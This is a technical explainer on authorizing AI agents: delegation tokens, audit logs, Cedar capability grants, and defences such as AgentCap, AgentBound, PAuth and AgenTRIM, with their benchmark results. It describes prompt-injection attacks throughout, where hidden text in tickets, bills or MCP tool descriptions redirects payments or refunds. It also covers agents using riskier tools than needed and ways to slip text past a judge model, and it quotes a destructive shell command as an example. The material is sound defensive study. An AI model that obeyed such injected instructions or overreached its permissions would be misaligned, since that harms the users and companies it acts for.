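Summarizer-tech is not allowed to read the admin policies, but it can get them through reviewer-ops if the service doesn't check the middle of the chain. Red Hat prevents this by checking every agent in the chain, which departs from the standard. A company can get the same protection within the standard if its authorization server never issues a token with a wider scope than the one it received. The narrowed scope is then in the token's main fields, which the service must check.

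Strict attenuation can leave a specialist agent unable to do its job. In the second row, reviewer-ops can read only public documents, so it is useless to Bob. Agents call specialists because the specialists can do things they cannot. In Uber's example, the agent that investigates an alert would need permission to change alerts before it could pass that permission to the agent that changes them. A company could instead have the user, or a rule that the user has accepted, grant the specialist its own permission for the task. The investigating agent then keeps its narrow permissions, but somebody has to approve the second grant, and the investigating agent must not be able to approve it.

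### Transaction tokens

Chains also form inside a single service. A payment tool may consist of a dozen small programs, and if each passes the agent's token to the next, the token can end up in any of their logs or crash reports. Kasselman and colleagues recommend that the tool exchange the agent's token on arrival for a transaction token, which is tied to the details of one transaction and cannot serve as an ordinary access token. An attacker who finds the transaction token for a $40 refund cannot use it to request a $4,000 refund, provided the programs check the requested amount against the amount in the token.

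Transaction tokens currently work only within one trust domain, a group of systems that accept the same issuer, so a tool that needs to call another company's service has to get an ordinary access token for it. According to the IETF's minutes, there are proposals to extend transaction tokens across domains.

### Uber's design

Uber has built a version of this for its own agents, which thousands of them use. Each agent runs in a workload with a SPIFFE certificate, and a central registry records which agents belong to which workloads. In the published example, the request passes through these steps:

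1. An engineer starts a session with the Oncall Agent.
2. To call the Investigation Agent, the Oncall Agent's software sends its workload certificate and the engineer's details to Uber's token service.
3. The token service checks the registry to confirm that this workload hosts the Oncall Agent. It then issues a token that lasts a few minutes and that only the Investigation Agent should accept.
4. The Investigation Agent checks the token and exchanges it for another, which it can use only at the MCP gateway. This token lists the engineer, the Oncall Agent and the Investigation Agent.
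5. The gateway checks the token, applies the rules for the requested tool, removes sensitive data where necessary and forwards the request.

The registry check stops a compromised workload from posing as an agent that runs elsewhere. It would not distinguish between two agents that share a workload, since both have the same certificate.

Uber first considered a separate proxy for calls between agents, then built the exchange into the software kit its developers use to write agents. Mathew and colleagues explain that an outside proxy cannot fully capture who started a task and which agents have handled it, because that information originates in the agent's own code. The drawback is that agents written before the kit supported the exchange do not preserve this information, and Uber is still converting them.

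Speed was the main worry, because one task can involve dozens of exchanges. Over about four days of measurements, 99% of exchanges finished within 40 milliseconds, and for most of that time 99% finished in under 10. Even at 40 milliseconds each, 30 exchanges in a row would add only 1.2 seconds. Uber gives no figures on security, such as how many requests the gateway refused or how often investigators used the chain. Its account is mostly about attribution and does not describe a rule that narrows permissions at each step.

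Okta's *Securing the agentic enterprise* calls Uber's design strong validation of the approach but says that most enterprises will never have the engineering organisation to build it. Okta wants to sell those enterprises an alternative, but its point is fair because Uber already had workload certificates, a central agent platform and staff to maintain a token service.

### Where the standards stand

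The broadest attempt at a common design is the Agent Identity Management System (AIMS), a model described in a draft by Kasselman and colleagues. It treats agents as workloads and combines existing standards, mainly SPIFFE and OAuth. IDPro's *Assembly Required*, an account by people involved, argues that the field has enough standards but has "an assembly gap".

The IETF's working group on workload identity, WIMSE, has since adopted Kasselman and colleagues' draft, and a successor, draft-ietf-wimse-aims, had replaced it by September 9, 2026. Adoption means the group will develop the text, which is still some way from an approved standard. Most speakers at the July meeting supported the work, but one objected that it conflated definitions, and another doubted that every agent is a workload, citing an agent that has only an account name and a secret.

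Two other drafts suggest that the existing parts do not yet fit together. McGuinness (2026), in *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, writes that no specification defines a consistent way to represent delegation across token types. Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues (2026), in *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, find no common rules for preserving and checking a chain of actors over several exchanges, and propose six options. The reversed fields in Red Hat's token are further evidence of these gaps. IDPro is probably right within one company, as Uber's system shows, but rules for delegation between companies are still missing.

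The Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant, or ID-JAG, deals with part of that problem and is the protocol behind Okta's Cross-App Access. The agent gives the company's identity provider proof that the user has logged in and receives a signed statement. It then exchanges the statement for an access token at the outside service's authorization server, so the user does not have to log in again. In Okta's test, the statement was valid for five minutes. ID-JAG is still a draft, and it works only with services that support it and trust the company's identity provider, so a company has to check each service its agents use.

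Carleton's August 2026 draft covers agents that act on their own behalf. Carleton works at Anthropic but describes the draft as exploratory and not the company's position. Under the draft's design, an administrator sets up an outside service once to trust the platform that hosts the company's agents. The platform gives each new agent a permanent identifier that is never reused, and signs a short-lived statement containing the agent's identifier and properties, such as its team. The service accepts agents that are new to it and maps their properties to permissions.

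This would remove the main excuse for sharing one credential, since a new agent needs no setup at the service. It also moves a lot of trust to the platform, because anyone who controls its signing key can invent agents with any properties they like. To retire an agent, the platform stops signing statements for it. With the five-minute statement in Carleton's example and a one-hour access token, a retired agent could keep its access for up to 65 minutes. The sections on security and attribution are still mostly placeholders.

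The US standards agency, NIST, is at an earlier stage. It published a concept paper on agent identity in February 2026, and its Center for AI Standards and Innovation has an initiative on standards for agents.

### What a log has to record

After an incident, investigators need to work out which agent acted, for whom and under what permission. Kasselman and colleagues list the minimum that a log must contain. For Bob's request, the entries might be:

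| Required record | Example |
|---|---|
| Agent's verified identifier | summarizer-tech |
| User or system it acted for | bob |
| Resource or tool | Q4 financial report |
| Action and decision | Read, allowed |
| Time and request identifier | 10:04:31, request 7f3d |
| Security checks or risk level that affected the decision | Agent's platform checks passed |
| Any later withdrawal of access, and its cause | None |

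The log must also reveal tampering. It should contain an identifier or fingerprint for each token rather than the full bearer token, which a thief could steal from the log. Carleton adds that services should identify an agent by both its issuer and its permanent identifier. Display names change, and two platforms may use the same identifier for different agents.

The minimum list covers only one agent and one user, so a company whose agents delegate to other agents should also record every agent in between. It should also record which version of the access rules applied. Otherwise, if an administrator narrows summarizer-tech's permissions on Tuesday, an investigator on Wednesday cannot explain why the agent could read a document on Monday.

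Even a complete log entry shows only that the agent used Bob's authority, which it would also have done if a hidden instruction had caused the request. Storing Bob's original message under the same request identifier lets an investigator compare what Bob asked for with what the agent did.

Many agents ask the user to confirm a sensitive action, but if the user clicks in the agent's own window, the only evidence of approval comes from the agent. Kasselman and colleagues therefore require the authorization server to make the final decision, for example after sending a prompt to an app on Bob's phone. The server records Bob's answer with the request identifier and the exact action he approved. This record is stronger evidence of approval because a compromised agent could not have written it.

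## How a capability grant is written and checked

After a service identifies an agent and the person it works for, it must decide whether to allow each request. Companies usually decide by role, a set of permissions for everyone who does the same kind of work. An agent with a support role might be able to read orders and issue refunds for any customer. A capability is narrower and authorizes a named action on a named object, such as refunding order 1001.

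Capabilities come from 1960s operating systems. Ordinarily, a program can open any file that its user can open. In a capability system, the program needs an unforgeable handle for each file, and the handle includes the right to read or write that file. Hardy's 1988 paper proposed this kind of system as a remedy for the compiler that overwrote the billing file.

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Dolabehera Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) applies the same reasoning to agents. It argues that software should check an agent's authority at each tool call, rather than rely on a broad credential from the start of the session. After reviewing 89 sources, it names two main unsolved problems: enforcing authority at the moment of the call, and aggregation bounds, which limit the combined effect of many permitted actions.

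### Levels of restriction

A grant can restrict an agent at five levels. For a support agent, the restrictions might be:

| What the grant restricts | Example |
|---|---|
| Tools the model sees | The list includes the refund tool but not the tool for deleting accounts |
| Tools it may call | The gateway refuses any call to the deletion tool |
| Arguments | A refund must be $50 or less |
| Data that comes back | A reply may contain at most 20 orders |
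| Authority it may pass on | A sub-agent may read orders but not issue refunds |

AWS's agent service, Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, has a gateway between agents and their tools. When an agent asks for the list of tools, the gateway leaves out any that its rules would always deny. AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* argues that a model cannot try to use a tool it doesn't know exists. That is mostly true, but a model can guess a tool's name or read it in a document, so the gateway still has to check every call.

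Returned data is harder to limit. *Agent Authorization Profile (AAP) for OAuth 2.0* (Cruz, 2026), an Internet-Draft that expired in August, proposes tokens that state a maximum reply size and the most sensitive class of data the agent may read. Size is a crude measure, since the draft's example limit of 10 MB would allow about 10,000 customer records of one kilobyte each. According to AWS's *Schema constraints*, AWS's rules can refer to a tool's output only through content filters. A company that wants a tool to return at most 20 orders would have to build that cap into the tool or limit an argument that sets the number of results.

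Cruz also covers authority that an agent passes on. Each token records how many times agents have delegated it and the maximum number allowed. A new token must have less authority than its parent in at least one respect, but a slightly earlier expiry time would satisfy that rule.

### A grant for refunds

Suppose a support agent is working on a ticket from customer C17 about order 1001. The company wants the agent to read C17's orders and to refund up to $50 on the order in the ticket. It could write this grant as two rules in Cedar, an open-source language that AWS developed for access rules. Some names are shortened here:

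```
permit (
  principal is AgentCore::OAuthUser,
  action == AgentCore::Action::"Orders___read_orders",
  resource == AgentCore::Gateway::"support-gateway"
) when {
  principal.hasTag("ticket_customer") &&
  context.input.customerId == principal.getTag("ticket_customer")
};

permit (
  principal is AgentCore::OAuthUser,
  action == AgentCore::Action::"Refunds___issue_refund",
  resource == AgentCore::Gateway::"support-gateway"
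) when {
  principal.hasTag("ticket_order") &&
  context.input.orderId == principal.getTag("ticket_order") &&
  context.input.amountCents > 0 &&
  context.input.amountCents <= 5000
};
```

Values in the rules that begin with "context.input" are arguments from the model's tool call, so a misled model can set them to anything. The tags come from a signed token, which the model cannot alter. In this example, the company's authorization server puts the customer and order numbers into the token when the ticket opens. If the model supplied both sides of the comparison, it could name any customer and pass the check.

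The amount is in cents because Cedar has no floating-point numbers, the usual format for fractions. The rule also requires a positive amount because a poorly written refund tool might treat a refund of minus $500 as a charge to the customer.

As AWS describes the process, the gateway takes the caller's identity from the token, the action from the tool's name and the inputs from the tool call. It then compares this request with every rule. It allows the request if at least one "permit" rule matches and no "forbid" rule does, and otherwise refuses it. Four requests from the agent would have these results:

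| Request | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Read the orders of customer C17 | Allowed | The customer matches the token |
| Refund $35 on order 1001 | Allowed | The order matches and the amount is within the limit |
| Refund $80 on order 1001 | Refused | The amount is over $50 |
| Refund $20 on order 1002, also from C17 | Refused | The order is not in the ticket |

The gateway would also refuse to delete C17's account, because no rule permits it. But it would allow a second $35 refund on order 1001, because these rules apply to each request separately, with no running total.

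If the customer adds another order to the ticket, the agent needs a new token. As an alternative, AWS offers rules that use a session's history. In one AWS example, an agent may transfer money to an account only if a tool call returned that account's number within the past hour. A similar rule could permit a refund if the ticket system had recently returned the order number. The company would also have to restrict which tickets the agent can open. Otherwise, the agent could gain the right to refund any order by opening a ticket that mentions it.

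### How AgentCap issues and checks a grant

Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao (2026), in *AGENTCAP*, describe a system that issues a short-lived capability token for each approved request. One of their examples is a banking agent. A request to send money goes through these steps:

1. Before the agent runs, someone writes a policy. It contains grants for individual actions, combinations of permissions that an agent may not hold together, rules for delegation, and conditions for revoking access. A program searches the policy for contradictions.
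2. The model proposes a tool call and chooses an intent, such as "pay_bill", from a fixed list.
3. The policy engine makes seven checks and refuses the request if any of them fails.
4. If all seven succeed, the engine signs a token that names the agent, session, action, resource and intent. In the banking example, it lasts 30 seconds and covers one call.
5. The agent's software presents the token with the call to a gateway. The gateway checks the signature, expiry, revocation status and remaining calls, and confirms that the agent, action and resource match. It then forwards the call to the tool.

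The seven checks in step 3 are:

| Check | What it means for the payment |
|---|---|
| The agent is not in quarantine | Earlier suspicious behaviour has not led the system to isolate it |
| The policy lists the capability | The list includes sending money |
| Protected arguments have a trusted source | The recipient does not come only from untrusted text |
| The policy permits the declared intent | "pay_bill" is on the list for this action |
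| The agent's trust score is high enough | The score is at least 0.8 |
| The agent holds every prerequisite token | It already has a valid token to read the balance |
| The new token creates no forbidden combination | The agent holds nothing that the policy forbids alongside payments |

The check on an argument's source does the most to stop a confused deputy. The policy author marks some sources as trusted, such as the user's instruction, and others as untrusted, such as the free text of a transaction record. If a record contains hidden instructions to pay an attacker, the engine refuses the payment because the recipient's name appears only in untrusted content. It would allow a payment to the same recipient if the user had asked for it. For refunds, the customer writes the ticket, so the company would have to trust the order field that its ticket system fills in, but not the customer's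 message.

A supervisor agent can pass a token to a worker agent in the same session. The worker's token covers the same action and resource, can't last longer or allow more calls, and must allow fewer further delegations. The gateway follows the chain from the worker's token back to the original, checking the signature, the limits and whether anyone has revoked the token at each step. It then checks the policy engine's signature on the original. These checks prevent a worker from gaining authority. However, because the worker's token must cover the same resource, a supervisor with access to all transfers on an account cannot limit a worker to transfers to one supplier.

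Revocation depends on the agent's trust score, which starts at 0.8 by default. Each refused request or other anomaly multiplies the score by 0.7, and each normal outcome closes 1% of the gap between the score and 1. If the score falls below 0.3, the system revokes all the agent's tokens and isolates the agent. Three anomalies in a row are enough to cause this from the default score, because they reduce it to 0.274.

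These defaults are harsh on an agent that makes payments. One refusal lowers the score to 0.56, below the 0.8 needed to send money, and the agent then needs 79 normal outcomes before it can pay anyone. An attacker who cannot get a payment through could still use hidden instructions to provoke three refusals and shut the agent down.

### Attack and task results

Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao tested AgentCap on two public collections of prompt injection tests. AgentDojo has 97 ordinary tasks and 949 attacked versions, covering banking, travel, Slack and office work. InjecAgent has 1,054 attacked cases, to which they added 51 without attacks. They wrote each policy from the descriptions of the tools and user tasks, then froze it before the test runs. Each combination ran once, with and without AgentCap, on two OpenAI models:

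| Test and model | Successful attacks, without and with AgentCap | Tasks completed under attack, without and with AgentCap |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 45.63%, 5.09% | 73.61%, 74.88% |
| AgentDojo, GPT-5.4 | 33.23%, 0% | 75.68%, 75.04% |
| InjecAgent, GPT-4o | 23.24%, 8.63% | 74.10%, 62.24% |
| InjecAgent, GPT-5.4 | 11.95%, 0% | 72.96%, 65.37% |

Successful attacks fell sharply in all four rows. AgentCap also prevented some ordinary work when there was no attack. On AgentDojo, GPT-4o completed three fewer tasks out of 97 and GPT-5.4 completed seven fewer. On InjecAgent's 51 clean cases, GPT-4o completed six fewer and GPT-5.4 three fewer. These are small numbers from single runs, so the differences between the models mean little.

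The zeros for GPT-5.4 do not show that the policy was complete. Some attacks on GPT-4o succeeded because the attacker changed an argument that the policy didn't protect, or because the hostile value came through a field that nobody had marked as untrusted. Others only aimed to change the agent's written answer, which a gate on tool calls does not check. GPT-5.4 presumably ran under a policy with the same gaps, so its zeros also depended on how the model behaved. The attacks were standard ones from the two collections, but an attacker who knew the policy would target the unprotected arguments.

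Policies written by hand also had an advantage here because the people who wrote them knew the tasks in advance. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao compared AgentCap with Progent, a system in which the model generates the policy for each task. With GPT-4o on AgentDojo, Progent completed 59.64% of tasks under attack, and AgentCap completed 74.88%. Progent's generated policies often refused legitimate values that they did not cover. If a company's users make unexpected requests, AgentCap would probably block more legitimate work than the benchmark results suggest.

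Issuing and verifying tokens adds little delay. The median time was 67 microseconds to issue a token, 80 to verify one, and 151 to verify a chain of three delegations. A gateway on another machine would add a network trip to these times.

AgentCap's policy language can limit the number of calls and the source of an argument, but not the argument's value. It therefore cannot express the $50 limit on refunds, which the refund tool would have to enforce.

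### Restricting MCP servers with AgentBound

AgentCap checks the model's requests but not the tools that carry them out. *AgentBound* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2025) addresses malicious or faulty tools. One example is an MCP server for Google Maps whose code secretly replaces Google's address with an attacker's. The model's request for a place's details is ordinary, so a check on the tool call finds nothing wrong.

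AgentBound's permissions resemble those on Android phones. Each MCP server comes with a manifest, a file that lists the kinds of access it needs, such as reading files or using the network. When the server starts, the user approves specific folders and addresses. AgentBound then runs the server in a container that blocks everything else, so the altered maps server could still reach Google but not the attacker.

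Bühler and colleagues used language models to write manifests for 296 popular MCP servers, at a total cost of $99.25. About 83% of the manifests included permission for outgoing network access, 80% for reading environment variables, and 74% for reading files. These permissions are broad, so most of the protection comes from the specific folders, variables and addresses that the user approves.

The AgentBound paper reports that 80.9% of the manifests checked by server developers were correct. Developers of 96 servers were contacted, but 74% did not reply. The figure matches 17 acceptances and 4 rejections, with another 4 cases still under discussion. A manual check of 48 servers is more informative. The generated manifest was identical to a person's for 28 of them, and most of the errors in the rest were missing permissions. Under AgentBound, a missing permission stops part of the server from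 working, while an unnecessary one would leave an opening for an attacker.

In one test, a malicious server stole an SSH key when it ran without AgentBound. With only the network blocked, the server could read the key but not send it. With file access restricted too, it could not read the key. Bühler and colleagues also tried 14 malicious or vulnerable servers from two public collections. AgentBound stopped eight, partly stopped one that combined several attacks, and failed to stop five.

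In one case, AgentBound failed to stop an attack from a server that gives the time. Its description included an instruction for the model to redirect cryptocurrency transfers to another address whenever it used a separate payment tool. The time server needed no extra access for this, and the payment tool contacted only permitted services. AgentBound did not block the transfers because it does not check who receives a payment.

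Running a server in AgentBound added about 90 to 430 milliseconds to its start-up time and less than a millisecond on average to each later operation. These delays are small for an agent that keeps its tools running throughout a session.

### A production policy engine

AWS's policy engine uses Cedar rules like those in the refund grant. It became generally available in March 2026 (*Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available*, 2026). AWS's tutorial *Getting started with Policy in AgentCore* sets up a refund tool with a limit just under $1,000. The gateway allows a test refund of $500 and refuses one of $2,000. The rule has no lower bound, so it would also permit a negative amount.

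A program can analyse Cedar rules mathematically before anyone uses them. In one AWS example, a rule requires a customer to be both a gold and a platinum member, so it can never permit anything because each customer has only one level. Another rule permits discounts for orders of at least 100 items or fewer than 100 items, which covers every order. The analysis detects both mistakes. It can also compare two versions of a policy and report the actions for which the new version is more permissive.

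The software that checks a rule cannot detect one that is valid but wrong. AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* describes a limit of "$500 or less", but the accompanying rule permits only amounts below $500. The mistake is harmless here, since it refuses a legitimate refund of exactly $500. A similar mistake in the other direction would permit something the company meant to forbid.

Ordinary Cedar rules depend only on the current request. AWS created Dogwood, a language that builds on Cedar, for rules that depend on earlier events. AWS's *Temporal policies* explains that a company can first run such a rule in a mode that records its decisions without enforcing them. AWS released Dogwood as open source, but InfoQ (2026) reports that the free interpreter is for testing, not production. If a company runs history-based rules itself, it needs a log with trusted timestamps, authenticated events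 and durable storage, because a missing or false entry can change a decision.

Since June 2026, AWS's rules can also use scores from filters that look for prompt injection, harmful content and sensitive data, according to *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore now supports Bedrock Guardrails in policy* (2026). These rules still apply a fixed threshold, but the filters that produce the scores can be wrong. A company should therefore keep its firm limits, such as the maximum refund, in rules that do not depend on a score.

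AgentCap, AgentBound and AWS's engine stop different failures:

| Failure | AgentCap | AgentBound | AWS's policy engine |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent requests an $80 refund when the limit is $50 | Does not stop it | Does not stop it | Refuses it |
| Hidden text in a bill changes the recipient of a payment | Refuses it if the policy protects the recipient and marks the text as untrusted | Does not stop it | Refuses it only if a rule ties the recipient to a trusted value |
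| A tool's own code sends data to an unapproved address | Does not stop it | Blocks it | Does not stop it |

### The purpose behind a request

A request can satisfy every condition and still work against the user. Suppose C17 falsely says that order 1001 arrived broken, and the agent refunds $35. Or suppose the agent follows hidden instructions in the ticket to refund $50, although C17 only asked about the delivery date. The gateway allows both refunds because the order and amount are within the grant. Bühler and colleagues call this the "semantic gap". The grant still limits the loss on each request to $50, but it doesn't check whether the refund is deserved.

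The broker in Hartman's draft ignores the agent's stated reason when deciding on a request, because the same model writes both the request and the reason. Text that misleads the model about one can also mislead it about the other.

Persuasive explanations still pose a risk even if the broker follows the specification, contrary to Hartman's conclusion. For moderate-risk requests, the draft shows the agent's explanation to the human approver, so an attacker who cannot influence the software can still try to persuade that person. It would be safer to show the approver the user's original instruction and label any text from the agent as unverified.

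AgentCap uses declared intent in a more limited way. The model must choose an intent from a fixed list rather than justify its request in free text, and the token records the choice. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao acknowledge that the declared intent does not prove a good purpose. In their tests, the tool's description gave the model the list of permitted intents, so a misled model could choose "pay_bill" for a payment to an attacker. The check on the recipient's source would then have to stop the payment. Their controlled tests do not measure how much the intent check adds by itself.

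Cruz's draft ties the purpose to the token and requires the service to reject requests that do not fit it. The purpose is stronger evidence if it comes from the user or the system that created the task, because a document that the agent reads later cannot change it. But somebody still has to list the actions that fit a purpose such as "research_and_draft_article", and the purpose is then little more than a name for a set of permissions.

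### Shells, browsers and screens

The refund rule is easy to write because the refund tool does one thing and has two inputs. A shell tool has one input, the command, which can do almost anything the user account permits. Cedar can match text only with simple wildcards, as AWS's *Limitations* notes. A rule that permits every command beginning with "git status" therefore also permits "git status; rm -rf data". This command reports on a code project and then deletes a folder.

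A stricter pattern could reject the semicolon, but an agent that writes software also needs to run it. If the agent may create a file and run it, the file can contain any code while the approved command stays the same. It is more reliable to restrict the shell's surroundings, as AgentBound does for MCP servers, by limiting the files, network addresses and credentials that any command can reach.

Browser agents have a similar problem. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to comment on issue 745 in GitLab, a service for managing software projects. The agent should be able to open that issue and write in its comment box, but do nothing else in the user's account. But its tools are clicks and keystrokes. A click at the same position may post a comment on one page and delete a project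 on another, so a rule about clicks cannot express the restriction.

The browser's network traffic is easier to interpret. Posting a comment sends a request to a particular address, however the agent moved the mouse. Christodorescu and colleagues describe ceLLMate, a system that enforces rules on these requests using information from the website's developers about what each request does. A company can then permit comments on issue 745 and refuse deletions, but each website has to supply the information. ceLLMate also doesn't help with a desktop program that changes files on the same computer without sending web traffic. For such programs, the company has to rely on the permissions of the account the agent uses.

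The permissions also need to change with the task. If the user next asks for a summary of issue 745, the agent no longer needs to write comments. By then it has read the issue, which may contain hostile text, so it cannot safely set its own new permissions based on everything it has read. Clearing the agent's memory before each task solves this but discards information the agent may need. Christodorescu and colleagues leave the problem open.

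A company can often avoid these difficulties by giving an agent a specific tool and taking away the general one. Both steps are necessary, because if the support agent also has a browser logged in to the company's payments dashboard, it can issue an $80 refund there without calling the refund tool.

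## Deciding how narrow a grant should be

The refund grant is easy to scope because every ticket needs the same two permissions. Much of the work companies give agents is less predictable. An agent is useful because it chooses its own steps, so nobody knows beforehand exactly which permissions a task will need.

*Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) gives the example of a coding assistant connected to GitHub. To summarise the open issues in one repository, the assistant needs two read-only tools. The next task, fixing a failed build, requires permission to change code, and the one after that may involve another repository. A grant that fits the first task blocks the second, while a grant that covers all three gives the assistant more access than it needs for each task.

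### Too wide and too narrow

Companies usually grant more access than is needed. Parkinson and colleagues cite a 2023 Microsoft analysis in which accounts used only 1% of their cloud permissions, and a study in which 99.8% of 447,000 automated GitHub workflows had more permissions than they needed.

People and ordinary programs mostly leave permissions they don't need unused, but agents often use them. In each of its 544 scenarios, the ToolPrivBench benchmark offers an agent three standard tools and three riskier ones, any of which can complete the task. To change an employee's manager, for example, the agent can use the normal HR system or write directly to the database. Six of the eleven agents in the original study chose a riskier tool unnecessarily in more than 30% of scenarios.

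A company's systems sometimes limit how narrow a grant can be. *Agent Security Meets Regulatory Reality* (2026) describes an agent that checked customers' identities for a financial business. The access system could not tie a credential to one agent's task, so the agent's tools got broad service accounts. Nobody had misused them, but the company could not justify the extra permissions in the access review, which was itself a compliance problem.

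A narrow grant makes the agent fail or ask for more. Anthropic has reported that users of its coding agent approved 93% of permission prompts. Many of those requests were probably harmless, so the figure does not prove carelessness, but people who approve nearly everything are likely to approve a harmful request too. Some users turn on automatic approval and no longer see the prompts. Developers can also reduce uncertainty by replacing an adaptive agent with a predefined workflow, as one developer quoted in *The Perils of Agency* (2026) did. This is safer but gives up the main reason for using an agent.

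### An administrator's fixed policy

The simplest method is for an administrator to list the permitted actions in advance, as in the refund grant. Microsoft's July 2026 guidance, *Least privilege for AI agents*, recommends giving each agent its own identity and a specific scope, according to Parkinson and colleagues. They point out that this is hard to do for a general-purpose agent, whose tasks have little in common. The method suits a company that runs many specialised agents.

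*Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents* (2026) measured the effect of giving agents fewer tools. In one scenario, agents used more powerful tools than necessary in 40% of runs. With fewer permitted tools, this fell to zero, but task success also fell by 10%. In another scenario, agents followed injected instructions in 90% of runs. A defence against injection reduced this by only 44%, to about half of runs, because hostile instructions are hard to tell from legitimate text.

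A fixed policy has to allow the largest legitimate request. If it caps payments at $500 and a user asks the agent to pay $100, the agent can still pay $499.

### Permissions derived from the request

*Beyond OAuth* (Sharma, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes PAuth, a system that uses the user's request to set the limit on a grant. An example of such a request is "If my Citi card balance is over $1,000, pay a quarter of it from my Chase account."

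1. The user signs the text, so the agent cannot change it, and both banks receive a copy.
2. A language model at each bank translates the request into a short program. Ordinary software then extracts a rule from the program. Chase's rule permits a transfer to the Citi card for a quarter of the balance, provided the balance is over $1,000.
3. The agent asks Citi for the balance. Citi returns $1,200, with a signed record of where the number came from.
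4. The agent asks Chase to pay $300 and attaches Citi's record. Chase checks the signature, works out a quarter of $1,200 and makes the payment.
5. If the agent asks Chase to pay $301, or to pay someone else, Chase asks the user for approval.

Sharma and colleagues tested PAuth on 100 tasks, most of them from AgentDojo, with simulated tools. They also scripted 634 calls that departed from the tasks by changing an amount or recipient, using an unnecessary tool or skipping a condition. PAuth stopped all 634, whereas an ordinary OAuth token that permits transfers would allow every call that changed only the amount or recipient.

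As originally worded, 71 of the 100 tasks ran without interrupting the user. The other 29 left out a detail or referred to a file, so PAuth asked for approval. After the researchers rewrote the tasks to include every detail, all 100 ran without interruption. They count the 29 interruptions as correct because the requests did not specify the action. That is logical, but people say things like "update my rent payment" to an assistant. If they have to supply the amount and the name of the payment, they are doing part of the agent's work.

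"Stopped" here also means that the user was asked a question. PAuth's questions are better than most because they give the exact amount and recipient. They should also be rarer, but the user still has to refuse the bad requests.

No attacker in this test adapted to the defence. Once a bank has its rule, hostile text cannot make the software ignore it, so an attacker would look for weaknesses elsewhere. One is the translation in step 2, where the model cannot browse the web but does read tool descriptions from all the connected servers. A hostile server could put instructions in its description. Another is a request that refers to a file. The agent may read the file, insert the missing value into the request and highlight that value when it asks the user to sign. If an attacker wrote the file, that value could be the attacker's account number.

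Translating a task cost between $0.002 and $0.038 on average, depending on the model, so price is not the obstacle. Adoption is harder because each service has to run a language model and receive the full text of the request, including parts that concern other companies.

### Tools revealed when a step needs them

Other systems change which tools the agent can use as the task proceeds. Betser, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *AgenTRIM*, begin before deployment by listing an agent's tools and running them to find out what they do. By default, tools that only read are low-risk, and tools that change something are high-risk. At each step, the agent proposes some calls and AgenTRIM decides which tools to make available:

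| Tools the agent proposes | Tools it gets for this step |
|---|---|
| Only low-risk | All low-risk tools |
| Only high-risk | Only the ones it proposed |
| Both kinds | All low-risk tools, while the high-risk ones wait for a later step |

A second language model, the judge, then approves or rejects each high-risk call. It receives a short summary of the task's progress but not the agent's reasoning.

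The second row is less strict than it looks, because a hijacked agent that proposes only the payment tool will get it, and the judge then has to stop the payment. When Betser and colleagues removed the judge, more attacks succeeded. But the judge reads a summary based partly on tool results, which is also where hostile text comes in.

AgenTRIM's evaluation used 629 attacked versions of tasks from the AgentDojo benchmark. AgenTRIM had a lower attack success rate than the unprotected agent and the benchmark's four built-in defences. It also completed more tasks than the unprotected agent, with and without attacks, which suggests it refused few legitimate calls. It took about 1.85 times as long and cost twice as much. The main comparison used one fixed style of attack, and the results for newer rival defences came from their own papers, so small differences between defences mean little. An attacker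 who knew about the judge might well do better by writing text that remains in the summary.

*Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive* (Iyer and Babu, 2026) replaces the judge with fixed rules. Its method, risk-aware causal gating, shows the agent a high-risk tool only if the tool is part of a plan for reaching the user's goal and a trusted step has established a required fact. For example, the email-sending tool stays hidden until the system has recorded "recipient confirmed", and text inside an email cannot create that record.

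The method also favors safer routes by choosing the one with the fewest points. Each step adds one point, and a high-risk tool adds four more points multiplied by a penalty that the operator chooses. With a penalty of 2, a high-risk tool adds eight points, so the system will take up to seven extra low-risk steps to avoid it.

Iyer and Babu wrote their own benchmark, with 100 simulated tools, 182 tasks and 240 attacks. Their test agent was a simple program that obeyed every injected instruction if the necessary tool was visible:

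| Tools shown to the agent | Attacks that caused the high-risk call | Tasks completed | Tasks needing authorization that failed because a tool stayed hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| All tools | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Tools whose inputs are ready | 75% | 100% | 0% |
| Tools on the route to the goal | 25% | 100% | 0% |
| Risk-aware gating, penalty 2 | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Risk-aware gating, penalty 0.5 | 0% | 89% | 50% |

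In the last row, the penalty was too small to make the system take the longer route, so it chose a shortcut through a high-risk tool. It then refused to show the tool because nothing had authorized it. The badly chosen penalty therefore caused false refusals without making the agent any safer.

Cleverer wording from an attacker would not have changed these results, because the agent already obeyed everything. Seven language models produced the same 25% without the gate and 0% with it. But the 25% reflects the test's design, since 20 of the 80 attacked tasks contained a dangerous shortcut. When attackers could forge the required facts, the rate with the gate went back up to 25%.

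The benchmark also accepts weak evidence as authorization. Reading an email can establish "recipient confirmed", and reading a file can establish "deletion approved". If a user asks for a reply to a hostile email, reading that email makes the send tool available just as the attacker's text reaches the model. Iyer and Babu acknowledge that gating does not check the arguments of an authorized call, so the attacker could still try to change the recipient. A company would need to check the arguments separately, as AgentCap or PAuth does.

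### Permissions that widen at a cost

The fourth method starts with a narrow grant and lets the agent obtain more for a limited time. Under elastic least privilege, the design that Parkinson and colleagues propose, the owner sets a baseline that the agent always holds and an outer limit that it cannot exceed without a change of policy. Between the two, additional permissions use up a budget:

Cost per minute = closeness factor × sum of (power × repetition factor)

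Power is 1 for reading, 3 for writing and 9 for administration. The repetition factor rises when the agent makes many requests in a short time. The closeness factor depends on how many of three properties the session has: exposure to untrusted text, access to sensitive data, and a way to send data out or change something. The factor is 1.5 for one property and 3 for two. The system never allows all three together, whatever the budget. A property stays with the session even after the agent gives up the permission that introduced it, because the model may still have the data in its input.

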